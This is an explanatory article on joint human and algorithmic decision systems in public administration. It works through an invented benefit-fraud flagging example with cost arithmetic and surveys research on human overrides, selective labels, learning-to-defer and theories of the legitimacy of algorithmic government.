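# Joint human and algorithmic decisions: transparency, audit and democratic override

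## What a joint human and algorithmic decision system is

In a joint decision system, an algorithm and one or more people both shape a decision about a person or a policy. The algorithm may be a statistical model trained on past cases or a plain list of if-then rules. It turns facts about a case into a score, a rank or a recommendation, and someone has some power to depart from the result. Welfare offices use such systems to choose which claims to check, courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again, and employment services use them to sort job seekers.

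People who deal with a government usually cannot switch to another provider, and they expect someone they elected to be accountable for the rules. The two main problems are therefore how to keep the rules public and constantly check the results, and who should make the final decision when the algorithm's output, the official's judgment and the elected body's position conflict.

### A city that checks benefit applications

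An invented city receives 10,000 applications for a housing benefit each year. Of these, 600 need investigation because the applicant has hidden income or made a serious mistake. The city cannot investigate everybody, so an algorithm scores every application and flags 1,000, of which 400 need investigation.

| | Needs investigation | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
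| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The algorithm finds two thirds of the cases the city is looking for, but 60% of its flags fall on people who did not need to be investigated. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the algorithm gets 9,200 applications right, while a program that flagged nobody would get 9,400 right and find none of the cases.

Caseworkers then review the flags. Over the year they clear 300, which sends those applications on to payment, and leave 700 for the investigators. The counts alone don't show whether they cleared the right ones. If they had picked the 300 at random, about 120 of those applications would have needed investigation, and the remaining 700 would have contained about the same proportion of real cases as the original 1,000. Caseworkers add something only if they do better than random selection, and how much better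 they need to do depends on how serious each kind of error is. They also never open the other 9,000 files, so they cannot catch the 200 cases that the algorithm missed.

Suppose a school cook submits an application. The city has already published its decision rule, which is the algorithm together with the weights and thresholds that turn its output into an action. A mismatch between declared income and payroll records adds 40 points, a change of address within the year adds 20, and any application with 60 points or more gets a flag. The cook has moved within the year, which adds 20 points. The program also multiplies one month of her pay by twelve, although the school does not pay her over the summer, so the result doesn't match her declared income. That adds another 40 points, and her application is flagged with a score of 60.

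Her file goes to a caseworker, along with the score and the two reasons for it. She has enclosed a letter from the school about the unpaid weeks, which the program cannot read. Facts about a case that only the human can see are called private information. A caseworker who reads the letter will probably clear the flag. Suppose this one is busy and lets the flag stand. The city then opens an investigation and withholds her payment.

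The score is a prediction, the flag is a recommendation, the caseworker's choice is a decision, and the stopped payment is the execution of that decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw the same distinctions and call for an auditable chain that links the source data to the action and its effects. In the city, this chain is a log of the cook's data, the points, the version of the rule in force that day, and the caseworker's name and stated reason. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the facts or the rule. *Technological Due Process*, Citron's 2008 law article on automated government in the United States, describes this problem in Colorado, where the state's benefits computer kept no record of the facts and rules behind its decisions.

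The cook appeals after receiving a notice that gives the reasons. A hearing officer reads the school's letter, ends the investigation and releases the money. At the end of the year, an auditor finds in the logs that term-time workers win their appeals unusually often. The auditor also has investigators check a random sample of the 9,000 unflagged applications. Without this sample, the city would learn the truth only about the applications it investigates, which statisticians call the problem of selective outcomes. A real city could estimate the 200 missed cases in the table only from such a sample, and the estimate would have a margin of error.

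The elected council receives the auditor's report, with the totals for flags, clearances, successful appeals and estimated misses. The council can keep the rule as it is, order the department to stop multiplying one month's pay by twelve, or suspend the algorithm.

### Who can overrule what

In a case-level override, an official departs from the algorithm's output in a single case. The caseworkers can do this by clearing a flag, and the hearing officer can do it on appeal.

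A rule-level override changes, suspends or ends the decision rule for all cases. The head of the benefits department could raise the threshold from 60 points to 65, which would have spared the cook without anyone reading her letter. Courts sometimes have this power too. Citron cites a 2006 ruling in which a federal court ordered New York City agencies to repair a benefits system whose drop-down menu left out a category of battered immigrants who qualified for food stamps.

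Democratic override is a rule-level override by voters, an elected body or a minister answerable to such a body. In the city, this power belongs to the council and ultimately to the people who elect it. The Texas legislature used such a power in May 2007, when it passed a bill requiring the state's automated benefits system to comply with federal law.

Colorado's experience shows why the levels need separate names. Between September 2004 and April 2007, by Citron's count, programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits computer. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any statute. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% a year after it. Throughout this period, eligibility workers reviewed the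 computer's recommendations and issued the final decisions. They knew at least some of the time that something was wrong, since they entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. But the workers could not change the rules, so even when they got around an error for one applicant, the faulty code kept making the same mistake in other counties.

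The city council can rewrite the points table, but it does not rule on the cook's application, and most people would be alarmed if it did. Final authority is the power to settle a decision or a rule so that no other party in the system can reverse it. No single body in the city has final authority over everything. The hearing officer settles the cook's case unless the cook or the department goes to court, while the council settles the rule within legal limits.

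### Where the person stands

Systems also differ in how directly a person is involved in each decision. In the most direct arrangement, a person approves every decision before it takes effect, as the caseworkers do for every flag. When Citron wrote, public benefits systems in California, Colorado, Florida and Texas worked this way, with the computer recommending a decision and a worker finalising it.

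Someone who watches for exceptions lets the system run and steps in when something looks odd or somebody complains. In the city, this is a supervisor who gets an alert if a neighbourhood's flags double in a week. Officials have a similar role in some Medicaid payment systems. If a doctor bills for twelve services where state policy normally covers ten, the computer pays for ten, and an official considers the other two only if the doctor asks for a review.

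The council holds the position furthest from each decision. It sets aims and reviews totals, and may never see an individual file. When a computer acts entirely alone, this is the only position people can hold. Citron gives the example of a program that enrols children for free school lunches by matching their names against benefit rolls, with no official able to intervene in an individual enrolment. Engineers often call the three positions human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

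A person who formally approves an algorithm's decisions may have little power to change them in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example from Poland. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers formally approved every decision and could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

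Even a person with time and real authority can rely too much or too little on an algorithm. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

Neither is easy to judge from how often people agree with a system. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That may be rubber-stamping, but an agreement rate depends on which cases are counted. The caseworkers in the invented example overturn 30% of the flags they review, which is only 3% of all 10,000 applications, so their office could report an agreement rate of 70% or 97%. Comparing clearances with errors is a better test. The caseworkers cleared 300 flags,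 but 600 of the city's flags are wrong, so they left at least 300 wrong flags in place. Automation bias could explain that, but so could files that contain nothing like the school's letter.

The evidence on aversion comes from the laboratory. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for instance about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The participants were volunteers at a university laboratory and online workers with a few dollars at stake, whereas an official's decision may affect a claimant's rent. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), found that people will use an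 imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. If officials behave the same way, a right to clear flags may make caseworkers more willing to work with the algorithm, whether or not it improves accuracy.

### Where the subject came from

The oldest strand is a debate within psychology over clinical and statistical prediction. An expert makes a clinical prediction by weighing the facts mentally, while a statistical prediction comes from a fixed formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared the two on tasks including academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better. As Dietvorst and colleagues recount, a later analysis pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found in 2000 that algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. This strong result has lasted, but it came mostly from studies that compared experts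 with formulas working separately. Such studies don't show what happens when a city caseworker sees the formula's answer first and may then change it.

Lawyers came to the subject through a long-standing distinction in American law between decisions about one person, which call for notice and a hearing, and general rules, which call for public participation. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver owed taxpayers a hearing on a special tax that depended on their individual circumstances. In 1915 it refused a hearing on an across-the-board tax, reasoning that not everyone can have a direct voice in a rule that covers so many people. Citron argued in 2008 that automated systems blur this distinction and escape both sets of safeguards. Programmers alter policy when they translate it into code, so they make new rules without public comment, and the computer then applies those rules to individuals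 who cannot find out the reasons. She doubted that human reviewers would help much, because automation bias would lead them to accept the computer's suggestion as the final decision. Her evidence for the bias came largely from research on people who operate automated equipment, such as aircrews, and she had no measurements of how welfare workers reached their decisions. Colorado's workarounds suggest that at least some welfare workers trusted the computer less than she feared.

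Citron's remedies included audit trails, written reasons from hearing officers, open source code, and testing before launch and after every policy change. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) applied the argument to scoring systems. They wanted regulators to be able to test the scores for fairness and accuracy, and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on them.

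The wider public joined the debate after May 2016, when the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica checked whether more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. (The same measure for the invented city is 600 wrong flags out of 9,400 applications, or 6.4%.) Northpointe, which made COMPAS, rejected the analysis on the basis of a different definition of fairness. It kept the program's exact calculations secret as proprietary.

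ProPublica also found a judge who estimated how much a risk score had affected a sentence. In Wisconsin in 2013, Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal of a year in county jail for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Judge James Babler rejected the deal, said Zilly's risk assessment was about as bad as it could be, and gave him two years in prison. After Northpointe's founder testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing, Babler cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score. Judges rarely quantify a score's effect like this, and one case cannot show how often scores change sentences.

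Much of the argument since then has been about authority. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that governments already have plenty of regulations and standards but lack a coherent account of who may govern these systems, who may govern with them, and on what basis. They dispute the assumption that a human's formal presence in the process is enough for accountability. They also argue for a "non-delegable core" of public decisions for which some person must remain answerable. They base this core on what governing requires, so a better algorithm would not change it.

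## When a human override improves the result

A caseworker who clears a flag is assuming that she has information the algorithm lacks. Whether her override improves the result depends on how good that information is and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in the criminal courts, write the two predictions like this:

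algorithm's prediction = f(X)

human's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is the set of recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. U is private information, which in a courtroom might be an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, which includes fatigue, a defendant's demeanour and other things that sway a judgment without revealing much about the outcome. f and g are the ways the algorithm and the human, respectively, turn what they have into a prediction. For the school cook, the payroll mismatch belongs to X and the school's letter to U. If the caseworker reads the cook's file at the end of a long Friday, the caseworker's fatigue belongs to ε.

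The comparison is easiest if the human handles the recorded facts exactly as well as the algorithm and reads the private information correctly. The algorithm then misses whatever U would have explained, while the human's judgment wobbles with ε. Neither can foresee pure chance. If these influences are independent and average out to zero, the human has the smaller mean squared error whenever

variance of U's effect on the outcome > variance of ε

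A human override improves the result only when facts known only to the official change the right answer more than noise changes the official's judgement. Officials often start at a disadvantage because they also make worse use of the information available to both them and the algorithm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied bail judges in New York City. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges gave the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

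### Broken legs, real and imagined

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review favoured formulas, also supplied the classic example of a justified override. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would keep the 90% estimate. The override is justified because the injury is easy to verify, its effect on his plans is obvious, and it is too rare for anyone to have built it into the formula.

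Someone who overrides the formula only for "broken legs", the rare and decisive facts it leaves out, can improve on its results even if she would be less accurate than the formula when deciding every case herself. This is because she keeps its consistency in all the other cases. This is complementarity, in which the human and the algorithm together do better than either does alone. But many facts seem decisive when they aren't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that the weaker bail judges in a large American city put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

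Court hearings can bring out information that an algorithm's data lacks. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted simple decision trees to more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions matched none of the trees that performed well. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these unmatched decisions and traced every one to an error in the data or forms, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked.

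The study also found a good deal of inconsistency. A magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Not all of that inconsistency is noise in the sense of ε, since some magistrates follow different rules. Two magistrates, for example, disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. The study compared decisions with each other rather than with what defendants went on to do, so it shows that magistrates use private information but not that they use it well.

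Kleinberg and colleagues compared the effects of private information (U) and noise (ε) by training a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded facts. Such a model reproduces the judges' habits, but it lacks U and averages out most of the noise. If private information helped the judges more than noise hurt them, the model should have done worse than the judges, but it did better. This result applies to the judges as a group. Angelova and colleagues made a similar comparison elsewhere and found a skilled minority of judges who outperformed the models of their own decisions.

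### The test for clearing a flag

Let p be the chance that a flagged application needs investigation, given everything the caseworker can see. A needless investigation costs c_w and a missed case costs c_m. If she clears the flag, she saves c_w when the investigation would have been needless, which has probability 1 − p, and she incurs c_m when it was needed, which has probability p. Clearing pays when

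p × c_m < (1 − p) × c_w

which rearranges to

p < c_w / (c_w + c_m)

Suppose the city council decides that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless investigation, so c_w is 1 unit and c_m is 2. The threshold is then one third. Since 40% of flags are right, a caseworker who knows only that a file is flagged should not override the flag.

If the caseworkers clear 300 flags at random, 180 people avoid a needless investigation, which gains 180 units, but the other 120 needed investigation, which loses 240. The city is 60 units worse off than with no review. If the caseworkers choose well enough that only 20% of the cleared files needed investigation, they gain 240 units and lose 120, leaving the city 120 units better off before counting the cost of reading the files. Because they had to read 1,000 files, the review is worthwhile only if reading each one costs less than 0.12 units, or about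 an eighth of the cost of a needless investigation.

Random clearing is also a weak baseline. The city could remove 300 flags by raising the points threshold, without anyone reading the cases. Suppose that 25% of the 300 lowest-scoring flags need investigation. Dropping those 300 would gain 225 units and lose 150, for a net gain of 75. Compared with raising the threshold, the caseworkers' private information is worth 45 units rather than 120.

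Angelova and colleagues compare each judge's bail decisions with the algorithm's at the same release rate, so that differences in leniency don't affect the comparison. Any remaining difference in defendants' misconduct reflects skill at prediction.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Those sums depended heavily on the council's ratio of 2 to 1. The table shows how many units the city gains compared with investigating nobody, first at that ratio and then if a missed case is only as bad as a needless investigation.

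| What happens to the 1,000 flags | Ratio 2 to 1 | Ratio 1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The city investigates all of them | +200 | −200 |
| Caseworkers clear 300 at random | +140 | −140 |
| Caseworkers clear 300, of which 20% needed investigation | +320 | −20 |

With no review, the system gains 200 units at 2 to 1 and loses 200 at 1 to 1. The algorithm and the applicants are the same in both columns, so the change of values alone decides whether the system, as it stands, should exist. At 1 to 1, it still makes a small loss even when the careful caseworkers review its flags. Clearing flags at random now improves the result, because a flag must have at least a one-half chance of being right to be worth keeping, and the average flag falls below that threshold. The council might still produce a net gain by flagging only the highest scores, if more than half of those flags are right.

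Investigators can establish how many flags are correct, but the council cannot learn from casework whether a missed case is twice as bad as a needless investigation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about risk scores in court, calling the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. Two judges can agree entirely about the risks and still choose different thresholds, because a strict judge will accept more needless detention than a lenient one to prevent crime.

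The two costs also tend to fall on different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a bad loan mostly hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant. In the city, a needless investigation hurts someone like the cook, while a missed case mostly costs taxpayers. The ratio is therefore a matter for the public, whoever has the authority to set it.

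Facts and values are harder to separate in practice. A caseworker may clear a flag because the applicant has just lost a child and an investigation would be cruel. She isn't making a prediction, so it would be wrong to judge her decision by whether it predicted correctly. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. It is one reason they like to study bail, since in many places bail judges are legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or offend.

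### Which files a person should read

The city's caseworkers read only flagged files. If they also read the 9,000 unflagged files, they could find some of the 200 cases that the algorithm missed. Finding all 200 would require reviewing every file without a mistake, and would be worth 400 units at the council's ratio, or about 0.04 units per unflagged file. Perfect review of the flagged files would clear all 600 wrong flags, which is worth 0.6 units per file. An hour spent on flagged files could therefore do more than thirteen times as much good as an hour spent on unflagged ones.

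In a third arrangement, the algorithm decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. The city might automatically pay any application that scores below 40 points, investigate any above 80, and have caseworkers read those in between. This simple version accounts for the algorithm's uncertainty but not for whether a person would decide those cases better than the algorithm.

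Learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, uses the human's decisions to train the program. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), for example, a program that hands a case to an expert is penalized for any mistake the expert makes. It also receives a fixed penalty, a twentieth of that for a mistake, each time it asks. It learns to ask when the expert is likely enough to be right to justify the fixed penalty. One test used photographs and three groups of human labellers, each of which the researchers had made reliable on different categories. For the photographs it handed over, the trained program chose substantially more accurate experts than a simpler program that picked an expert at random whenever its confidence was below 50%.

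In that test, however, the humans and the program looked at the same pictures. Private information is harder to handle because the program can estimate its uncertainty only from X. This makes broken-leg cases dangerous, since the formula's score can look certain even when a decisive fact is missing from X. With the cook's 60 points, a person would read her file under the 40-to-80 rule. If some other harmless mismatch had added 30 points, she would have 90, and nobody would open the school's letter.

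A trained program could partly overcome this by learning that caseworkers do unusually well on school employees' files. It would need past files that record both the caseworker's judgment and the correct answer. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes such records are available. Its analysis does not cover experts whose behaviour changes over time, as it would in an office with staff turnover. The paper also lists unclear accountability among the risks when a model and a human share a decision.

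### Why overrides are hard to score

Most public bodies don't have records like that. Suppose the caseworkers made the 300 good clearances. At the end of the year, the city knows that 340 of the 700 applications its investigators opened needed investigation. It doesn't know how many of the 300 cleared applications did, because nobody investigated them. The 20% figure is available here only because the example is invented.

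The problem of selective outcomes therefore affects cleared flags as well as unflagged applications. Computer scientists usually call it selective labels, after *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). D'Amour encountered it as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted software to help decide on small loans. When the software and a human officer disagreed about a loan, the company could check who was right only if the officer had approved it, because a refused loan had no repayment record.

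The city cannot tell from the year's records whether all, some or none of the 300 cleared applications needed investigation. Clearing them gained 300 units if none did and lost 600 if all did.

The caseworkers gained the city 120 units by clearing 300 files. An evaluation would instead show a loss of about 137 units if it assumed that cleared applications resemble investigated ones with similar scores. About 49% of the investigated applications needed investigation, and the evaluation would apply that rate to the cleared files. The better the caseworkers are at picking out harmless files, the more real cases remain among the investigated ones, and the worse this method makes the caseworkers look. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns against the general form of this mistake and calculates a range of possible results instead of a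 single figure.

Comparing caseworkers is a better way to estimate how many real cases they clear by mistake. If the city assigns files at random, every caseworker gets roughly the same mix. When a strict caseworker clears almost nothing, investigators check nearly all her files and find that about 40% of the flags are right. That means about 400 real cases in every 1,000 files, so a colleague who passes on 700 files containing 340 real cases must have cleared about 60 real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same logic, since lenient judges release some of the defendants whom strict judges would jail. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about what the judges could see.

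Officials also see the outcomes of only some of their decisions, which distorts what they learn from their work. The city's records show every needless investigation that a caseworker let through but none of the real cases she wrongly cleared, so she may conclude that she should clear more. A bail judge has the opposite experience, because a released defendant's new crime may reach the newspapers while a needless detention leaves no trace. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports tentative signs that people work better with AI when they learn how each case turned out. Caseworkers almost never learn this about the flags they clear.

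## Arguments over who should have the last word

Being right more often doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide. A dentist may know far better than her patient which tooth has to come out, but she still needs the patient's permission to pull it. Similarly, a caseworker who clears flags at random makes the city's results worse, but that alone doesn't justify giving the algorithm the last word on her files.

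Governments rarely get permission from each person their decisions affect. They need legitimacy, which gives a public body the right to impose its decisions on people. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or public approval. They ask why Magistrate Smith is entitled to set someone's bail and Joe, who doesn't work for the court, is not. If Joe were better at forecasting, the court might want to hire him, but his skill alone wouldn't give him the right to set bail.

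### Outcomes, procedures or both

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists think a procedure is legitimate because it produces good results, so they should let an algorithm decide whenever it is more accurate than officials, and keep a human override only where overrides improve the results. If an algorithm also chose better policies than voters do, they would have to let it replace elections too.

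Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the ideal result in advance. They judge a procedure by other virtues, such as whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute to it. They don't accept accuracy as a reason to give an algorithm the last word.

Danaher prefers a mixed view because a purely instrumentalist or purely proceduralist view can justify too much. An instrumentalist might have to accept cruel treatment of witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and a proceduralist might have to accept a clearly harmful decision because officials had treated everyone with respect. On the mixed view, accuracy counts in an algorithm's favour, but a loss of understanding or participation can outweigh it.

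Flint, Michigan, faced this choice in 2018. Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the city had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it returned to human judgment, which found defective pipes far less often. An instrumentalist would call this a mistake, while a proceduralist could defend it if the residents had a fair say. The mixed view values both finding the pipes and giving residents a say, but it doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

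It is also unclear what it would mean for an algorithm to be more accurate than voters. A program might forecast better than voters whether a policy will reduce unemployment, but accuracy is harder to define when researchers use language models to summarise what a whole population wants, as some now do. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no collective will exists apart from the procedures people use to express it. They would let such summaries guide public debate but never bind anyone. An instrumentalist can reply that some policies are more just than others whatever anybody wants. Even if so, programmers have no agreed record of just policies on which to test a program.

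### Danaher's case against algocracy

Algocracy, as Danaher uses the word, is government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. His argument follows one by the philosopher David Estlund against epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund begins with premises that look plausible and shows that they lead to an unwelcome conclusion. In Danaher's version, the steps are:

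1. Some outcomes are better than others regardless of the procedure that produced them, and we should judge the legitimacy of procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds the authority.

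Estlund resists this conclusion because a legitimate procedure must also be justifiable to people for reasons they can understand. Experts may be unable to explain what they know, or to make the explanation clear to anyone else. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely to have this problem, so he adds an argument of his own:

5. Legitimate procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
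6. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits participation and comprehension.
7. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Step 6 depends on opacity, which Danaher distinguishes from the more familiar worry that governments collect data in secret. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a program puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the program's directions. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than a system's purpose. They must be able to scrutinise the factors that lead to a decision, though they don't have to follow every calculation.

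Designers could in principle build systems that people understand. Danaher expects this to be very difficult, because companies and agencies keep their programs secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to explain, and new programs run on top of old ones until hardly anyone can follow the whole system. These obstacles are real but vary greatly between systems, so step 6 is a strong objection to some algorithms and a weak one to others. The invented city's points table has none of these obstacles, since the cook can add 40 and 20 for herself.

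Danaher doesn't recommend resistance, in the sense of blocking or dismantling these systems. The technologies that supply their data are everywhere and easy to overlook. Refusing to use the systems would also have moral drawbacks, since an understaffed tax agency that gave up its algorithms would catch fewer evaders, leaving less money for public services. He adds that a carefully built algorithm might be less biased than the officials it replaced.

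Danaher then considers four ways to keep the algorithms and still preserve participation. Human review fails if the reviewers can't understand the system, and if only specialists can, rule by experts (epistocracy) replaces rule by algorithms (algocracy). Drugs or implants that improve thinking might help more people reach the level of today's experts, but the most complex systems would still be beyond them. Citizens could record officials with their own cameras and sensors, which would give them more data but wouldn't help them understand how an algorithm used it. Finally, each citizen could have a personal AI assistant. Danaher objects that citizens would depend on whoever built the assistants, and could defer to them without understanding the decisions. He ends by suggesting that review and enhancement together might work, though he isn't very confident that the enhancement will arrive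 in time.

His objection to assistants looks weaker now than it did in 2016. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that general-purpose AI could help courts, legislators and the public examine large government records at much lower cost. A claimant who asks an assistant to explain a decision still has to trust the answer, but she can compare it with the record or with another assistant's answer.

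Danaher's objection to human review also treats two tasks as one. To explain why a program gave an application 60 points, someone has to understand the program. To release the cook's payment, the hearing officer only had to read a letter and have the power to act on it. Opacity hinders the first task much more than the second.

### Does opacity remove legitimacy?

Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, would weaken step 5. In his version, a lack of comprehension and informed participation counts against a decision's legitimacy, but other reasons can outweigh it. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use an opaque algorithm has to justify doing so.

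He does not think governments can meet this burden just by publishing the code. That would be like holding a public consultation that is open to everyone but in a place people can reach only by helicopter. Learning to read an algorithm also takes resources, and the people most affected by welfare algorithms often have the fewest. Most other voters have little reason to learn, since one vote is unlikely to change anything.

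Chomanski then turns to the officials and imagines a Queen Oona who judges criminal cases. She is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A sage begins to advise her without giving reasons, and independent auditors find that her verdicts become more accurate. They later find that the sage alone would be more accurate still, so Oona defers whenever the two disagree. Chomanski thinks we should welcome each change. He argues that a judge deciding alone wouldn't be transparent either, because research on real judges has found that their stated reasons are a poor guide to what influenced them.

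The comparison with real judges is fair, but the story relies mainly on its auditors, and it doesn't explain how they know who was guilty. Real auditors face the problem of selective outcomes, and they can't measure the accuracy of a value judgement. Stated reasons, which the sage doesn't give defendants, are useful even when they are insincere, because people can dispute them. If a caseworker writes that the cook hid income, the cook can produce the letter and show that she didn't, whatever the caseworker was really thinking.

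Chomanski concludes that real voters may have little to lose from algocracy, because they already understand little of what governments do. This conclusion underrates what a few informed people can do for the rest. Most residents of Broward County never studied COMPAS, but a public argument about it followed after a handful of journalists did.

Volkov (2025) raises a different objection to the argument in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. He accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov therefore thinks that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to them, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

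The first part of this is persuasive. If the city keeps its fraud thresholds from the public but gives the cook reasons, a hearing and her money back, it wrongs her far less than if it stops her payment without explanation. The second part matters mainly for a government run entirely by an algorithm. In a joint decision system, the council, the department and the caseworker still have obligations to the cook, so they are at fault if the software prevents them from giving her reasons they owe her.

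### Raz and the authority of a score

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a different test. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked how anything could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it directs. Its main condition, the normal justification thesis, is that a person has reason to obey an authority if doing so would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgment would. The authority should base its directives on those reasons, and its directives then replace her own weighing of them.

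An algorithm might meet the main condition for authority over some officials but not others. At the council's ratio of 2 to 1, a caseworker who clears flags at random would do better to accept every flag, while a careful colleague would do worse. Even over the first caseworker, the algorithm's authority would be limited, because the score does not reflect the school's letter and so cannot replace her judgment about what the letter means.

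An official would also need some way to tell whether the algorithm deserved her obedience. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about an authority's legitimacy before they are justified in following it, and treats this condition as a weakness in Raz's theory. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, denies that ordinary people must always be able to recognise legitimacy. But an official who is about to stop someone's payments should have some evidence that the score is reliable. She could get that evidence from tests of past results without understanding the program, so a missing audit matters more here than opacity.

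A score may still lack the authority to direct action. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's ideas to government and distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives reasons to act. The cook's 60 points are at most a reason to believe that her application has a problem. The city gives the instruction to investigate everyone with 60 points.

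Raz's test works less well for the council itself. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. A panel of economists might write a better budget than the council, but most people would still deny that the panel had the right to impose it. Stephen Darwall, whose rival theory Star and Delmas discuss in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, ties authority to a person's standing to make demands on others and hold them accountable, which an adviser doesn't gain by giving good advice.

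### A right to a human decision

Many governments have endorsed some right to have a person decide. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to challenge an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decision-making, and a ban on machines for certain kinds of decision. The usual defence of such a right is that people deserve to have another person consider them. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and so reject the common reply that human judgment is too flawed to be worth protecting.

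Huq examined four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and found that none supports it in general. The first is accuracy, but machines are often more accurate. The second is the individual's interest in participating and giving reasons. Huq doubts that a defendant without legal training understands a criminal court much better than they would understand an algorithm, and he thinks that a quick judgment by a powerful stranger may be more humiliating than an impersonal score. The third is that machines neither consider people individually nor give reasons. But police also stop people in the street without giving reasons, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases without giving them. The fourth is the wider effect on society, including on who holds power.

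He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protection for due process, privacy and equality. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a review of the article in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese agrees and thinks people may one day demand a right to have a machine decide.

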